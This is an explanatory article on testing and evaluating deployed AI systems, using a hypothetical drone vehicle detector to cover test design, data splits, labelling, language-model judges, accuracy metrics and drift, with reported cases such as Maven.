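# Test and evaluation of deployed AI systems: relating inputs to outputs and detecting drift

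## What test and evaluation is, and why AI systems are tested from the outside

Test and evaluation is the practice of finding out what a system can and cannot do by running it under stated conditions and judging the results. Engineers have long applied it to aircraft, missiles and software, and they now apply it to systems that contain artificial intelligence (AI). Testing produces measurements, such as the number of vehicles a program found in a set of photographs. Evaluation compares those measurements with what somebody expected or required, which helps people decide whether to buy the system, repair it or approve it for use. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies advisory study for the US Department of the Air Force (DAF), also distinguishes collecting data from comparing expected with actual performance.

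Much of the detailed public writing on test and evaluation comes from US military acquisition, the process by which the Department of Defense (DoD, or the Pentagon) develops and buys equipment. The department has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, and some of its offices now publish under that name. *Developmental Test and Evaluation (DT&E)*, from the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, describes the work as "the deliberate exercising" of components or systems and the evaluation of their responses. That description fits both jet engines and AI models, but testers have much less to reason from with most modern AI models than with a jet engine, for which they also have the drawings and the physics.

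### A rule learned from examples

In conventional software, a programmer turns requirements into written instructions. For example, a program for finding vehicles in aerial photographs might flag every rectangular patch that is between four and twelve metres long and brighter than the ground around it. A reviewer can read this rule and predict, without running the program, that it will miss dark vehicles and flag the roofs of sheds. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls AI built from hand-written instructions "procedural AI". This category includes expert systems and conventional grammar checkers, and the guidebook recommends testing such systems like any other software.

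Machine learning produces a rule differently. Developers collect a large number of photographs in which people have marked the vehicles, then run a training procedure that repeatedly adjusts the numbers in a very flexible mathematical function until its outputs agree well with the markings. The finished function is the model, and the adjustable numbers are its parameters. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) describes the result as decision logic that an algorithm has drawn from data, often without human involvement. Inside a larger product, the model works as an input-output function. A vehicle finder, for example, takes a photograph and returns a list of boxes, each with a score.

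A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, may have billions. Some conventional programs are also enormous, but these models are harder to review because their parameters generally have no straightforward meaning in terms of the problem. A reviewer who opened the file would find long tables of numbers and instructions for multiplying them. Checking those instructions line by line can confirm that the computer does the arithmetic correctly, but it can't show whether the model can find trucks in an image. Most of what people know about a model's behaviour therefore comes from choosing inputs, running them and examining the outputs.

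Aircraft testers also work from the outside, but they can rely on physics. An aircraft's performance changes smoothly across most of its range, so a tester who has measured it at two altitudes can estimate it at the altitudes between, and theory predicts exceptions, such as near the speed of sound. Learned models usually have no such theory. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, a small change in the input can cause a large change in the output, and failures may be scattered throughout the range of inputs rather than concentrated at its edges. Good results on two photographs are therefore only weak evidence that a model will do well on a third that looks, to a person, like something halfway between them.

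### Looking inside: interpretability and formal proof

Two lines of research aim to reduce the amount of testing needed. One of them, interpretability research, tries to explain why a model produces the outputs it does. One of its tools, the saliency map, estimates which parts of an input most influenced the output. Suppose a saliency map for the vehicle finder highlights the road surface more strongly than the truck standing on it. The tester now has reason to suspect that the model will miss trucks parked in fields, but still has to collect photographs of trucks in fields and test the model on them.

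Another tool, Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME), makes many slightly altered copies of one input, for instance by blanking out some of the pixels, runs them through the model and fits a simple linear formula to the outputs. LIME probes the model entirely from the outside, and its explanation holds only for inputs close to the original. In early 2025 the Pentagon assessed that theoretical understanding of learned models remained limited and had not yet produced practical tools for mapping where a model performs well or poorly.

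Formal methods, where they work, provide stronger assurance than any amount of testing. They use mathematics and logic to prove that software has a stated property for every input in the range the proof addresses, including inputs no tester would have thought to try. In safety-critical systems, analysts have used these methods to show that a network can never produce a particular hazardous combination of outputs.

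Scale and rounding both limit what can be proved about a neural network. The Department of Defense guidebook cites a tool called Neurify, which in 2018 verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons (simple computing units), and notes that a large language model is orders of magnitude bigger. Most proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while many models run on low-precision numbers, and the small rounding errors can add up.

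The main difficulty with proving that a vehicle finder works is that a proof needs a precise statement of what is to be proved. An analyst can write down that brightening every pixel by one per cent must not make a box disappear, but nobody can define mathematically what a truck looks like from above, which is largely why a model is trained to find them. Proof can therefore put limits on some kinds of bad behaviour, mostly in small networks, but testing is still needed to establish whether the model finds trucks.

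### Vehicles seen from the air

In a hypothetical complete product, a drone photographs the ground, a model draws a box around each vehicle in the photographs, and an analyst looks at the boxes on a screen and reports what is there. The developer trained the model on summer photographs from one country. The owner declares an operational envelope, the range of conditions in which people are supposed to use the system. It covers farmland and small towns, daylight with clear or lightly overcast skies, a camera pointing almost straight down, and vehicles without camouflage. These limits are invented, but researchers have found that terrain, weather, sensor angle and camouflage all matter in practice.

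A change of terrain brings other differences with it. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025), a study by Carnegie Mellon University, the US Army's research laboratory and others, starts from the observation that detectors trained in one region often do poorly in another. It attributes this to differences in road networks, urban layouts and local vehicle types, as well as lighting, camera angle and image resolution. Adding synthetic images of the new region to the training data raised a standard detection score by between 4 and 23 per cent over training on the old region alone, which gives a rough idea of how much performance the detectors had lost by moving to the new region.

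Drones add further variation. Vehicles look small from the air, and *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) points out that altitude, viewpoint, background and weather differ substantially both between and within collections of drone images. An infrared camera works better in the dark, but it would give a model trained on ordinary photographs a different kind of image.

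Maven, a targeting and intelligence platform used by the Pentagon, identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeated in 2026. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. These figures are old by the standards of the field, and newer models may do much better, but they show that a single overall percentage is a poor guide to performance in bad weather.

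An opponent chooses camouflage, unlike terrain or weather. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on photographs of 15 classes of uncamouflaged military vehicle and tested it on 303 real photographs of vehicles under foliage, netting or multi-spectral covers, which hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor. Performance dropped substantially. Adding artificially camouflaged pictures to the training data raised the detection score, which runs from 0 to 100, by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for netting. The gain for multi-spectral covers was only 4.4 points, even after the researchers had tuned their image generator on real examples.

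Their photographs were close-ups taken from the ground, so the vehicles mostly stayed visible and the difficulty was telling one type from another. From the air, a vehicle may fill only a few pixels, and camouflage can plausibly hide it completely. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that, because of camouflage, automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets at the front.

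### Model, system, operators

Testers can examine the drone product at three levels. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets out the Department of Defense's procedures for the operational testing of AI, defines an AI model as a component that produces outputs from a given set of inputs, and an AI-enabled system as any system that operates wholly or partly using AI. It tells testers to examine the model alone, its interaction with the other components, and its interaction with the people who use it.

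Testing the model alone is cheap because a tester can run thousands of marked photographs through it on an office computer and count the hits, misses and false alarms. In a test of the whole system, the photographs come from the drone's own camera, perhaps through a dirty lens, and the model runs on whatever computer the drone can carry. Engineers often compress a model to make it fit, and the compressed version may not behave like the original, so the manual calls for testers to consider the effects of compression and conversion.

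The third level includes the analyst. An analyst who accepts every box will pass the model's false alarms up the chain of command, and one who ignores them gets no benefit from a good model. The Department of Defense guidebook defines trust as properly calibrated when people's reliance on a system matches its actual performance. It also recommends evaluating operator training with representative troops and warns against using engineers, contractors or hand-picked "golden" crews. A high score for the model therefore doesn't guarantee good results at the other two levels, while an alert analyst can catch most of a mediocre model's errors.

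Tests supply evidence for verification and validation, two terms that often appear alongside test and evaluation. Verification establishes whether a system meets its specification, and validation establishes whether it suits its intended use in the real world. Suppose the contract for the drone system requires it to find 90 per cent of vehicles in daylight photographs of farmland, and it finds 93 per cent. The system passes verification, but it will fail validation if the unit that receives it spends most of its time watching forest tracks at dusk. Machine-learning developers call the examples they use to adjust a model while building it "validation data", but good results on that data are not evidence that the system suits its intended use.

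### Developmental and operational testing

The three levels concern what testers examine, but military acquisition also divides testing by purpose. Developmental testing takes place while engineers are designing and building the system. Testers look for faults and check components, subsystems and finally the whole product against the technical specification. Operational testing checks whether ordinary users can do their job with the system in realistic conditions. US law, in a section titled *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, defines it as a field test "under realistic combat conditions". In a developmental test of the drone system, the manufacturer's engineers might fly it over a range where trucks stand at known positions. In an operational test, a regular reconnaissance unit would fly the drone during an exercise, with tired analysts at the screens and an opposing force trying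 to hide.

Aircraft have traditionally completed developmental testing before starting operational testing. According to the National Academies, a system that fails developmental testing goes back to the designers, and one that passes moves on to operational testing. If it fails there, it returns to developmental testing. If it passes, it can be fielded, meaning put into real use. The Air Force later declares an initial operating capability and then, sometimes years later, a full operating capability, which marks the end of testing and development.

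The sequence makes sense for a fixed product. The aircraft that squadrons fly matches the version the testers flew in every respect that matters, so the test results still describe it fairly. The National Academies conclude that this approach has worked well for most weapons for seventy years but fails for AI. Developers retrain models as conditions change, so the product keeps changing. The committee also considers it certain that fielded models will meet conditions that their training data did not contain. The Pentagon's developmental testing office, in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, calls fixed configurations "a thing of the past" and wants testing to continue after fielding.

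That may overstate the case a little, because an owner can freeze a model so that its parameters stay exactly as they were on the day of the test. But freezing restores only half of the old assumption, because the seasons still change, the unit still moves to another country, and the opponent still buys netting.

### Two explanations for a disappointing system

The drone system might find 93 per cent of vehicles in its tests, and a year later the analysts might complain that it misses half of them. The tests may have overstated the system's performance from the start, perhaps because the test photographs looked too much like the training photographs or because the testers tried only the easy part of the declared envelope.

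Something similar happened to an experimental Air Force target-recognition program, which Defense One reported under the headline *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program performed well under perfect conditions, but its performance fell sharply after a subtle change. It was right about 25 per cent of the time, while its confidence was 90 per cent. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the case in 2021, blamed the training data. The program had not deteriorated, but its earlier success was weaker evidence of its ability than it had seemed.

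The other explanation is that the tests were sound and something has changed since. Drift is any such change after fielding, whether in the inputs, the correct answers or the system itself. For example, opponents may have started to use camouflage, or a software update may have altered the model.

The two explanations look the same to the analysts because vehicles go unreported either way. The owner can begin to separate them by running the original test photographs again. If the system now fails on pictures it used to get right, it has changed. If it still passes, the owner can test it on fresh photographs taken across the whole declared envelope. Failure on those suggests that the original tests overstated its performance. If it does well on the fresh photographs too and fails only on those from current missions, conditions have moved away from those in which anyone tested it.

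## Choosing the inputs and judging the outputs

An owner who wants fresh photographs from across the declared envelope has to decide which ones to take. The vehicle finder's envelope covers every field and small town in daylight, in any season, and nobody could photograph more than a tiny part of it. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that established test methods require some way of dividing or bounding the possible behaviours, so that a sample can stand for the whole, but don't require a list of every behaviour. The tester also needs to know the right output for each photograph in the sample, which often takes more work than collecting the photographs.

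### Dividing the envelope into conditions

Testers usually start by listing the conditions that might affect the output and splitting each into a few values. They might label the sky "clear" or "overcast", and the drone's height "low" or "high". *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a 2010 guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts splitting continuous quantities in this way among the practical difficulties of testing. If the model fails only at heights around 300 metres, a tester who flies at 150 and 450 metres will miss the failure. And if nobody lists wet ground as a condition, the tests will include it only by chance.

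The simplest plan changes one condition at a time. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) describes a test of a pedestrian detector in which the researchers varied one condition, such as clothing or weather, and held the rest constant. The failures clustered around small pedestrians (children), poor contrast with the background, and fog. The researchers judged the fog, set at 50 per cent, plausible in real use, so they counted the failures in it against the detector.

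This plan identifies the condition responsible for a failure, but it can't show what happens when conditions combine. The vehicle finder may detect a truck in shadow or through a dirty lens, but miss it when both conditions are present.

A designed experiment varies several conditions together, following a plan that lets the tester separate their effects afterwards. If all the town photographs in a test were taken on cloudy days and all the farmland photographs on sunny ones, a tester who finds that the detector does worse in towns can't tell whether the buildings or the clouds are the cause. A designed experiment would include equal numbers of photographs for each of the four combinations of place and weather. The tester can then compare towns with farmland, compare cloud with sun, and check whether cloud reduces the detector's performance more in towns than in farmland, an effect statisticians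 call an interaction.

*Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failure* (2026) applied analysis of variance, the standard calculation for such experiments, to computer-vision models. In one of its three experiments, the calculation identified complex backgrounds as the main misleading cue the model relied on, and partly hidden objects as the main gap in its training. Extra training to repair the model cut a measure of its sensitivity to the background from 89.8 to 9.8, but its sensitivity to camera angle rose from 2.2 to 134.5, which a test of backgrounds alone would have missed.

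Designed experiments estimate performance between the tested points, which is risky with learned models because their performance may not change smoothly. According to the Department of Defense guidebook on developmental testing, such experiments tend to overestimate how predictable a learned model is and to miss its worst behaviour. The guidebook suggests measuring average and worst-case performance separately. A designed experiment may be enough to measure the average, but to find the worst cases, testers search, using each result to choose the next test. If the vehicle finder misses a truck at the edge of a shadow, the tester might move the truck a little at a time in a simulated scene to see how far the failure extends. Existing tools for automating such searches rely on an approved simulation being available.

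### Thirteen tests for ten conditions

Ten on/off conditions give 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, combinations. If each combination needs its own flight, few owners will pay for them all. Combinatorial testing requires only that every combination of any two or three conditions appear in the test plan. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Lei and Kacker, 2008), an article that preceded the NIST guide of the same name, includes a plan that covers all three-way combinations of ten conditions in 13 tests. Here is that plan with invented conditions for the vehicle finder as column headings, where 1 means that the condition is present.

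| Test | Over-cast | Low sun | Town | Trees | Wet ground | Moving | High flight | Dirty lens | Truck | Close together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
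| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 13 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Any three columns, such as "town", "trees" and "dirty lens", contain all eight patterns of 0 and 1 somewhere in the 13 rows. Ten conditions form 120 trios, and each trio has eight patterns, which makes 960 three-way combinations to cover. Thirteen tests are enough because each test covers 120 of these combinations, one for each trio.

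The number of tests grows roughly in proportion to v<sup>t</sup> log n, where n is the number of conditions, v the number of values each can take, and t the number of conditions in each combination. With 20 conditions of five values each, Kuhn and colleagues needed 444 tests to cover every three-way combination and 3,019 to cover every four-way combination. Going from 20 conditions to 30 raised the four-way figure only to 3,749. The number of tests therefore grows much faster with the size of the combinations than with the number of conditions.

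The 13 tests can't cover all four-way combinations, because any four conditions can combine in 16 ways. In the table, only tests 2 and 4 combine a town, trees and a dirty lens, and the sky is overcast in both. If the detector fails only when the lens is dirty and trees cast hard shadows across a town street under a clear sky, it may pass all 13 tests.

### How failures have to arise for this to work

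Combinatorial testing is based on the assumption, stated in *TestifAI* (2026), that most failures involve only a few conditions. The evidence for this comes mainly from ordinary software. In a NASA database application that NIST examined, single values triggered 67 per cent of the failures, combinations of up to two values triggered 93 per cent, and combinations of up to three triggered 98 per cent. No failure in any of the applications studied needed a combination of more than six values. NIST describes these results as "not conclusive". In one test on a module from an aircraft collision-avoidance system with deliberately planted faults, covering all pairs of values exposed only 53 per cent of the faults, and the testers needed combinations of up to five values to expose them all.

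Another assumption is that one test of each combination is enough. In NIST's example, a program has a faulty line that runs only when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300, so any test with such values will reach it. A learned model has no such line, and it may find one truck under trees but miss the next because the shadow has a different shape. Each row of the table therefore needs many photographs, and the number depends on how precise an estimate the owner wants.

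Recent evidence on learned models is mixed. Wan and Wang (2026), in *M³-Test*, tested four models that answer questions about pictures. They degraded each picture in five ways (such as blur) and each question in five ways (such as typing errors), each at four strengths. That gave 40 single changes and 400 pairings of a changed picture with a changed question. For the two Qwen models, 26 to 29 per cent of the questions that survived all 40 single changes failed under at least one pairing. Yet fewer than 0.6 per cent of the paired tests on those questions failed, so the failures were spread thinly over many questions.

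Wan and Wang then compared ways of spending 25 further tests per question on the Qwen models. A plan that covered all pairs of values found 53 to 57 per cent of the vulnerable questions. Trying the strongest degradations first found 65 to 68 per cent, and ordering the tests by where other models had failed found about 80 per cent. The pairwise plan treated the type and strength of each degradation as four separate conditions, so it could easily miss a failure that needed a particular combination of all four. Combinatorial plans still seem a sensible start when a tester knows nothing about where a model fails, but records of similar models' failures may be more useful.

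Testers can also use the method to audit photographs they already have. NIST gives an example with four on/off conditions and four tests. The tests cover all four on/off combinations for only two of the six pairs of conditions, so the pairwise coverage is one third. Testers who did the same count on an archive of mission photographs might find that none shows a wet town in low sun.

Researchers disagree about how well coverage predicts a learned model's errors. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) found a correlation between coverage and test error on images of handwritten digits, contradicting earlier critics who had denied there was one. Handwritten digits are much simpler than drone images of countryside, so the correlation may not hold for those. The owner can still use low coverage to identify conditions nobody has tested.

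### Four sets of data

Photographs lose much of their value as evidence once the developer has worked with them, however carefully testers chose them. The Department of Defense manual on operational testing, issued in December 2024, therefore divides data into four sets. Developers use the training set to adjust the model's parameters, and the manual forbids using it to evaluate operational performance. The validation set comes from the same population of data as the training set. Developers use it to check how well the model is learning and to tune settings such as how fast training changes the parameters.

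The test set is used to measure the finished model. It may also come from the same population as the training data, and developers and testers share it so that both measure the model in the same way. The independent test set has no items in common with the other three sets, and testers do not share it with the developer. It should represent real operations, allow for faulty inputs, and mix conditions like those in the training data with new ones. It may include synthetic images. For the vehicle finder, it might contain images of summer farmland from the original country, winter farmland from another, and a few frames corrupted by a failing camera.

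A developer who can run a test set repeatedly will fit the model to it, even without intending to cheat. If the developer builds 20 equally good versions, their scores will still differ by chance, and the developer will keep the version with the highest score, which overstates its ability. The developer may also look at the missed vehicles and collect training photographs that resemble them. After many rounds, the score reflects how well the model suits those particular test photographs. A set that the developer has never seen gives a fairer result. The manual leaves this set with the operational testers, who work with a "trusted agent" whom the program manager appoints to help maintain the data.

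Sets with no items in common can still contain near-duplicates. Two frames taken a second apart, for example, are different photographs but show the same trucks on the same road. Testers can better guard against this overlap by assigning each flight, place or season to only one set. When they give the developer failures from the independent set to fix, that part of the set is no longer independent, which is one reason to keep adding to it, as expected under the manual. The manual does not yet apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), because the Pentagon considers test procedures for them immature.

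### Where the right answers come from

Even well-chosen photographs are of little use if nobody knows which ones contain vehicles. Testers call the source of correct answers an oracle, and the difficulty of finding one is the oracle problem. For the vehicle finder, the usual oracle is a person who draws a box around every vehicle in each photograph.

Labellers' mistakes distort the score. If a labeller overlooks a truck and the model finds it, the correct detection is scored as a false alarm. If both overlook a truck under a tree, nobody records a miss, and the model looks better than it is. A test range avoids both errors because the testers know where they parked the trucks, but few owners can afford to test everything on a range.

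Having several people label the same items gives an idea of how much they disagree. The raw percentage of agreement can mislead when one answer is very common. Imagine cutting the drone's photographs into small tiles, of which about one in a hundred contains a vehicle. Two labellers who each marked 1 per cent of the tiles at random would still agree on 98 per cent of them, nearly all empty. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

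κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. The random labellers would score about 0, and perfect agreement scores 1.

In *SciIntBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether language models comply with research-integrity norms, three people labelled 1,000 model responses using the same written rules. Kappa for each pair of labellers was between 0.85 and 0.89, which is high, but all three agreed on only 88.3 per cent of the responses. Labellers could easily disagree more often about aerial photographs, in which a vehicle may be only a few pixels wide.

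### Tests that need no marked answers

Because labelling is slow, testers have adapted several methods from ordinary software testing that look for signs of errors without a full set of correct answers. Differential testing gives the same input to several similar systems and treats disagreement as a sign that at least one is wrong. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe its use on models that steer self-driving cars, where testers flagged an input if one model's output differed from the rest. An owner with three vehicle-detection models from different companies could run all of them on last week's unlabelled mission photographs and send an analyst only the photographs on which the models disagree.

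The method can't detect an error that every system makes. Three detectors that all learned from summer photographs may all miss a white truck on snow. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) offers a way to measure this risk. For each image, it calculates the proportion of errors common to all the detectors, then averages these proportions over the images and subtracts the average from one. A result close to one means that the detectors rarely fail together. The calculation needs known answers, so an owner would have to run it on labelled photographs before relying on disagreement between the detectors on unlabelled ones.

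In metamorphic testing, the tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. The drone's camera points almost straight down and the drone can fly in any direction, so turning a photograph by 90 degrees should turn the boxes with it and change nothing else. Slightly brightening the photograph should leave the boxes where they were. Cropping away the left half should remove the boxes there and keep those well inside the right half. Pasting a clearly visible truck into an empty field should add exactly one box. The tester can check all this without knowing how many vehicles the original contains.

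A model can pass many such checks and still be useless. A detector that never draws a box passes the turning, brightening and cropping tests and fails only the one that pastes in a truck. The checks also depend on the tester knowing what should stay the same. Wan and Wang's degraded questions, for example, are a fair test only if the typing errors leave the meaning intact. Two people checked 300 of the questions and found the meaning intact in every one.

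Fuzz testing feeds a system random or unexpected inputs to find crashes, security holes and other gross failures. For the vehicle finder, these might be a truncated file, an entirely black frame or pure static. The oracle only has to check whether the software crashes or reports a convoy in the static. Random inputs cover combinations of settings inefficiently. For ten settings with four values each, NIST reports that a planned set covers every three-way combination in 151 tests, while random generation needs more than 900. Even if the system survives thousands of random inputs, the owner learns almost nothing about whether the model finds trucks in ordinary photographs.

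Testers sometimes combine these methods. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite a case in which fuzzing and metamorphic checks together exposed critical errors in a self-driving system's obstacle-detection module.

### Language models as judges

Software can score the vehicle finder's boxes by measuring how much each overlaps the box a person drew, but it can't easily score prose. Suppose the product also writes a short report for the analyst, such as "three trucks on the farm road, heading north". Many wordings would be correct, and people can't read every report from a large test, so testers increasingly use a language model to grade the text.

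*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 such judges with human verdicts, using about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers from which experts had picked the better one, the judges matched the experts 79 to 85 per cent of the time. Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was much lower, between 0.38 and 0.51. Chance may not account for the whole difference. If the two answers in a pair won equally often, correcting 85 per cent for chance would give a kappa of about 0.70. The raw percentages also leave out pairs that the experts called ties, which probably explains some of the rest. Either way, a judge with 85 per cent agreement is less reliable than it appears.

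Results varied greatly with the task. On JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers, kappa ranged from 0.27 for the weakest judge to 0.88 for the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. An owner therefore can't assume that a judge that grades chatbot answers well will also grade reconnaissance reports well.

A judge can also be consistent but biased. When Norman and colleagues repeated the test, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash each gave nearly the same verdicts as before, but the order in which the two answers appeared strongly influenced both. Showing each pair in both orders exposes this bias. There was little evidence for an older worry that judges prefer longer answers, since the correlation between length and verdict was below 0.011 for every judge.

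Judges do better with detailed marking instructions. *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that respond to computer break-ins, had language models grade the agents' work against a rubric. A security expert then graded a sample without seeing the models' scores. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.96 and differed by at most one point for 98 per cent of the checkpoints in the sample, though the comparison used only one expert.

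Even a good judge makes some errors. Wan and Wang used a small language model to grade answers that didn't exactly match a reference answer. They re-examined the most doubtful of the resulting failures and could confirm only 80 to 89 per cent of them. For the drone reports, it would be sensible to give the judge the known facts and ask it narrow questions: whether the number of vehicles is right, whether the location is right, and whether the report mentions anything that isn't there. People should still regrade a sample.

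### Why accuracy misleads when vehicles are rare

Once testers know which outputs were right, they need to summarise them. The obvious summary is accuracy, the percentage of correct answers. Suppose a test uses 10,000 tiles cut from drone photographs, of which 100 contain a vehicle, and the detector produces these invented results, laid out in what testers call a confusion matrix:

| | Vehicle present | No vehicle | Total |
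|---|---|---|---|
| **Detector reports a vehicle** | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| **Detector reports nothing** | 20 | 9,780 | 9,800 |
| **Total** | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The detector is right on 80 + 9,780 tiles, so its accuracy is 98.6 per cent. A broken detector that never reported anything would be right on all 9,900 empty tiles and score 99 per cent.

Recall and precision describe the results better. Recall is the share of real vehicles that the detector finds, here 80 out of 100, or 80 per cent. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct, here 80 out of 200, or 40 per cent. The broken detector has a recall of zero. Under the Department of Defense manual, test plans should include accuracy, precision and recall, along with measures suited to the mission.

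The owner can trade precision for recall, or recall for precision, by changing how high a box's score must be before the analyst sees it. With a lower threshold, the system finds more of the vehicles but usually raises more false alarms, so recall rises and precision falls. A unit searching for a single missile launcher may accept dozens of false alarms for each real find. An analyst watching ten screens, however, may start to ignore a system whose alerts are mostly false.

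Precision also depends on how common vehicles are in the test. Suppose the developer tests the same detector on 10,000 tiles, half of which contain a vehicle, and it finds vehicles and raises false alarms at the same rates as before. It will find 4,000 of the 5,000 vehicles and raise about 61 false alarms on the 5,000 empty tiles. Its precision is now over 98 per cent, although the model hasn't changed. An owner who reads that figure in a brochure and then flies over empty farmland should expect more than half of the reports to be wrong.

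## From test results to expected performance in use

The brochure figure of over 98 per cent was correct for the conditions tested, but the owner wanted to know about nearly empty farmland. Any forecast based on a test result can go wrong in a similar way, even if the testers made no mistakes.

Suppose the vehicle finder found 93 per cent of the vehicles in its acceptance test, and the owner expects it to find about 93 per cent on missions. That expectation rests on four premises:

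- The fielded system is the test article, meaning the exact version and configuration that the testers ran.
- The test conditions represent the conditions of use.
- The testers judged the outputs correctly.
- The system's behaviour between the tested points resembles its behaviour at them.

Richard and colleagues divide the problem in nearly the same way. They argue that test evidence comes from one test article, one set of conditions, a sample of test points and a choice of measures. This evidence supports a claim about the fielded system only to the extent that each of these matches real operations.

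### The tested system and the fielded system

Once somebody updates the model, the fielded system is no longer the one that was tested. It can also differ from the tested system when the model file is unchanged. An installer may set a different score threshold, or a unit may receive drones with a cheaper camera. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Pentagon's AI office, MITRE and Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, also mentions worn sensors and algorithms that keep learning in use. An AI agent that keeps a memory between tasks also changes, even if nobody updates its software.

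The owner can check much of this directly. A digital fingerprint of the model file shows whether anyone has altered it, and a list of settings shows whether the threshold is the one the testers used. The owner can also run the same 1,000 photographs through the test version and a fielded drone and compare the boxes. This catches differences that the fingerprint misses, such as rounding on a different chip. It doesn't test the camera, so somebody also has to photograph the same scenes with both cameras.

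If test results applied only to a system identical to the one tested, they would be worthless after the first security patch. Owners therefore need a way to show that a particular change doesn't invalidate the results. With conventional software, an engineer can often do this by reading the code and confirming that a patch affects only, say, a drone's login screen. This doesn't work for a retrained model, because nobody can tell from the new parameters which outputs will change.

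### Conditions missing from the test

The Air Force target-recognition program that Major General Daniel Simpson described in 2021 is a clear case of unrepresentative conditions. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. On the second set of data, its accuracy was about 25 per cent, but its confidence was 90 per cent.

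The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the result can't show how much of the fall was due to the angle. The second test exposed the weakness before anyone relied on the program in combat, but an owner who had seen only the first result would have had no warning.

A system can use low confidence scores to flag unfamiliar inputs for a person to check, but only if the scores are well calibrated, meaning that about 90 per cent of the outputs with a score of 90 per cent are correct. In Simpson's case, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 65 percentage points, and a filter that passed only high scores would have let through many wrong answers. Developers usually set and check confidence scores on the same kind of data they use to build the model, so the scores can fail in the same new conditions as the model does.

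Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator whom the article cites, attributes such "brittle" behaviour to training data with too many images from one vantage point. Makers of self-driving cars can collect more data. The armed forces may have plenty of overhead imagery, but they can't easily photograph Russian or Chinese missiles from other angles.

The Maven platform had similar trouble with weather and terrain. According to The Kyiv Independent, the figures that Bloomberg published in 2024, about 60 per cent for Maven and 84 per cent for people, were rates for identifying a tank, and Maven's fell to 30 per cent in snow. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, described the effect of terrain in a 2026 interview with The Wire China:

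| Place | What changed | Reported performance |
|---|---|---|
| Desert | Developers had trained the algorithms on drone footage from the Middle East | "Good enough" after early difficulties |
| Philippines | Mostly green background, different objects | 30 per cent or lower |
| Ukraine, at first | Snow, Russian tanks, tanks with their turrets blown off | 10 to 30 per cent |
| Ukraine, after retraining | The developers added new images, including satellite pictures of Russian tanks | Rising again, no figure given |

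Manson doesn't explain whether these percentages are recall, precision or something else, so they give only a rough idea of the size of the collapse. The premise about conditions failed again. It can be hard to satisfy, as the tanks without turrets show. The fighting itself produced them, so a tester preparing before the war would have had few to photograph. Retraining helped, but it took time, and Manson points out that a force most needs the algorithms to work in the opening days of a war.

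The problem has continued at sea. In 2023 the US military began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels, and it has since shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that can recognise a Chinese destroyer. But Manson reports that accuracy is still well short of what anyone would want. Some boats carrying these algorithms have only one camera, and a drop of ocean spray on the lens can interrupt tracking. A successful demonstration does not establish how often a system will recognise a destroyer when its lens is wet.

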